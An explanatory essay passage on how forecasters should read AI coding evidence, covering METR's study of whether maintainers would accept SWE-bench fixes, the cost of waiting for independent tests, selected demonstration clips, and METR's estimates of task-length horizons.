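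Some rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke something else, and others were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the reviewer's complaints and try again. The study therefore matters most for forecasts about agents that work unsupervised. METR had earlier found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers, at a time when the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. The new result makes that finding a little less surprising.

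A forecaster who knows that a benchmark score overstates acceptable work by a factor of about two can halve the score, but can't make a similar correction for a demonstration clip that may be the best of twenty attempts.

The correction may change over time. METR found that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, which would mean the benchmark was becoming more misleading. But when METR counted only models that held the record at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The data therefore don't show whether forecasters should discount next year's scores more heavily.

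Independent tests also have faults. METR's four reviewers covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. They worked on old code without the automatic checks they normally use, and they might have recognised some of the human fixes. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests, although OpenAI's audit suggests that many such failures were unfair. METR checked this assumption on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a good fix. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count of faulty problems, but OpenAI deliberately audited problems that o3 struggled with, and a small random sample of failures by several models could easily include fewer bad tests.

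METR could carry out the study because Epoch AI had kept the code that each model wrote. When such work is published, outsiders can investigate questions that the maker never considered, months after the score came out. Carl Brown had a similar advantage when he checked Devin's Upwork job. A company can also publish the complete output of a single demonstration and let programmers run it. The company would still have picked the task, but viewers could at least see whether the result worked.

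Independent tests take time. METR published its study on 10 March 2026, more than five months after the release of the newest model in it, Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then Anthropic had released two newer versions of its larger model, Opus. Answer.AI's trial of Devin appeared ten months after the launch videos. Until such tests appear, forecasters have only the maker's evidence and a few hurried impressions, but a crowd that waits for them may get a good estimate of a system people no longer use.

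Forecasts that extrapolate from independent measurements can also be too low. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In early 2026 the highest estimate was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the blog Planned Obsolescence published a forecast of 24 hours to allow for faster progress. METR then estimated about 12 hours for the next Claude Opus model, released only two and a half months after its predecessor. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the same blog, the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.
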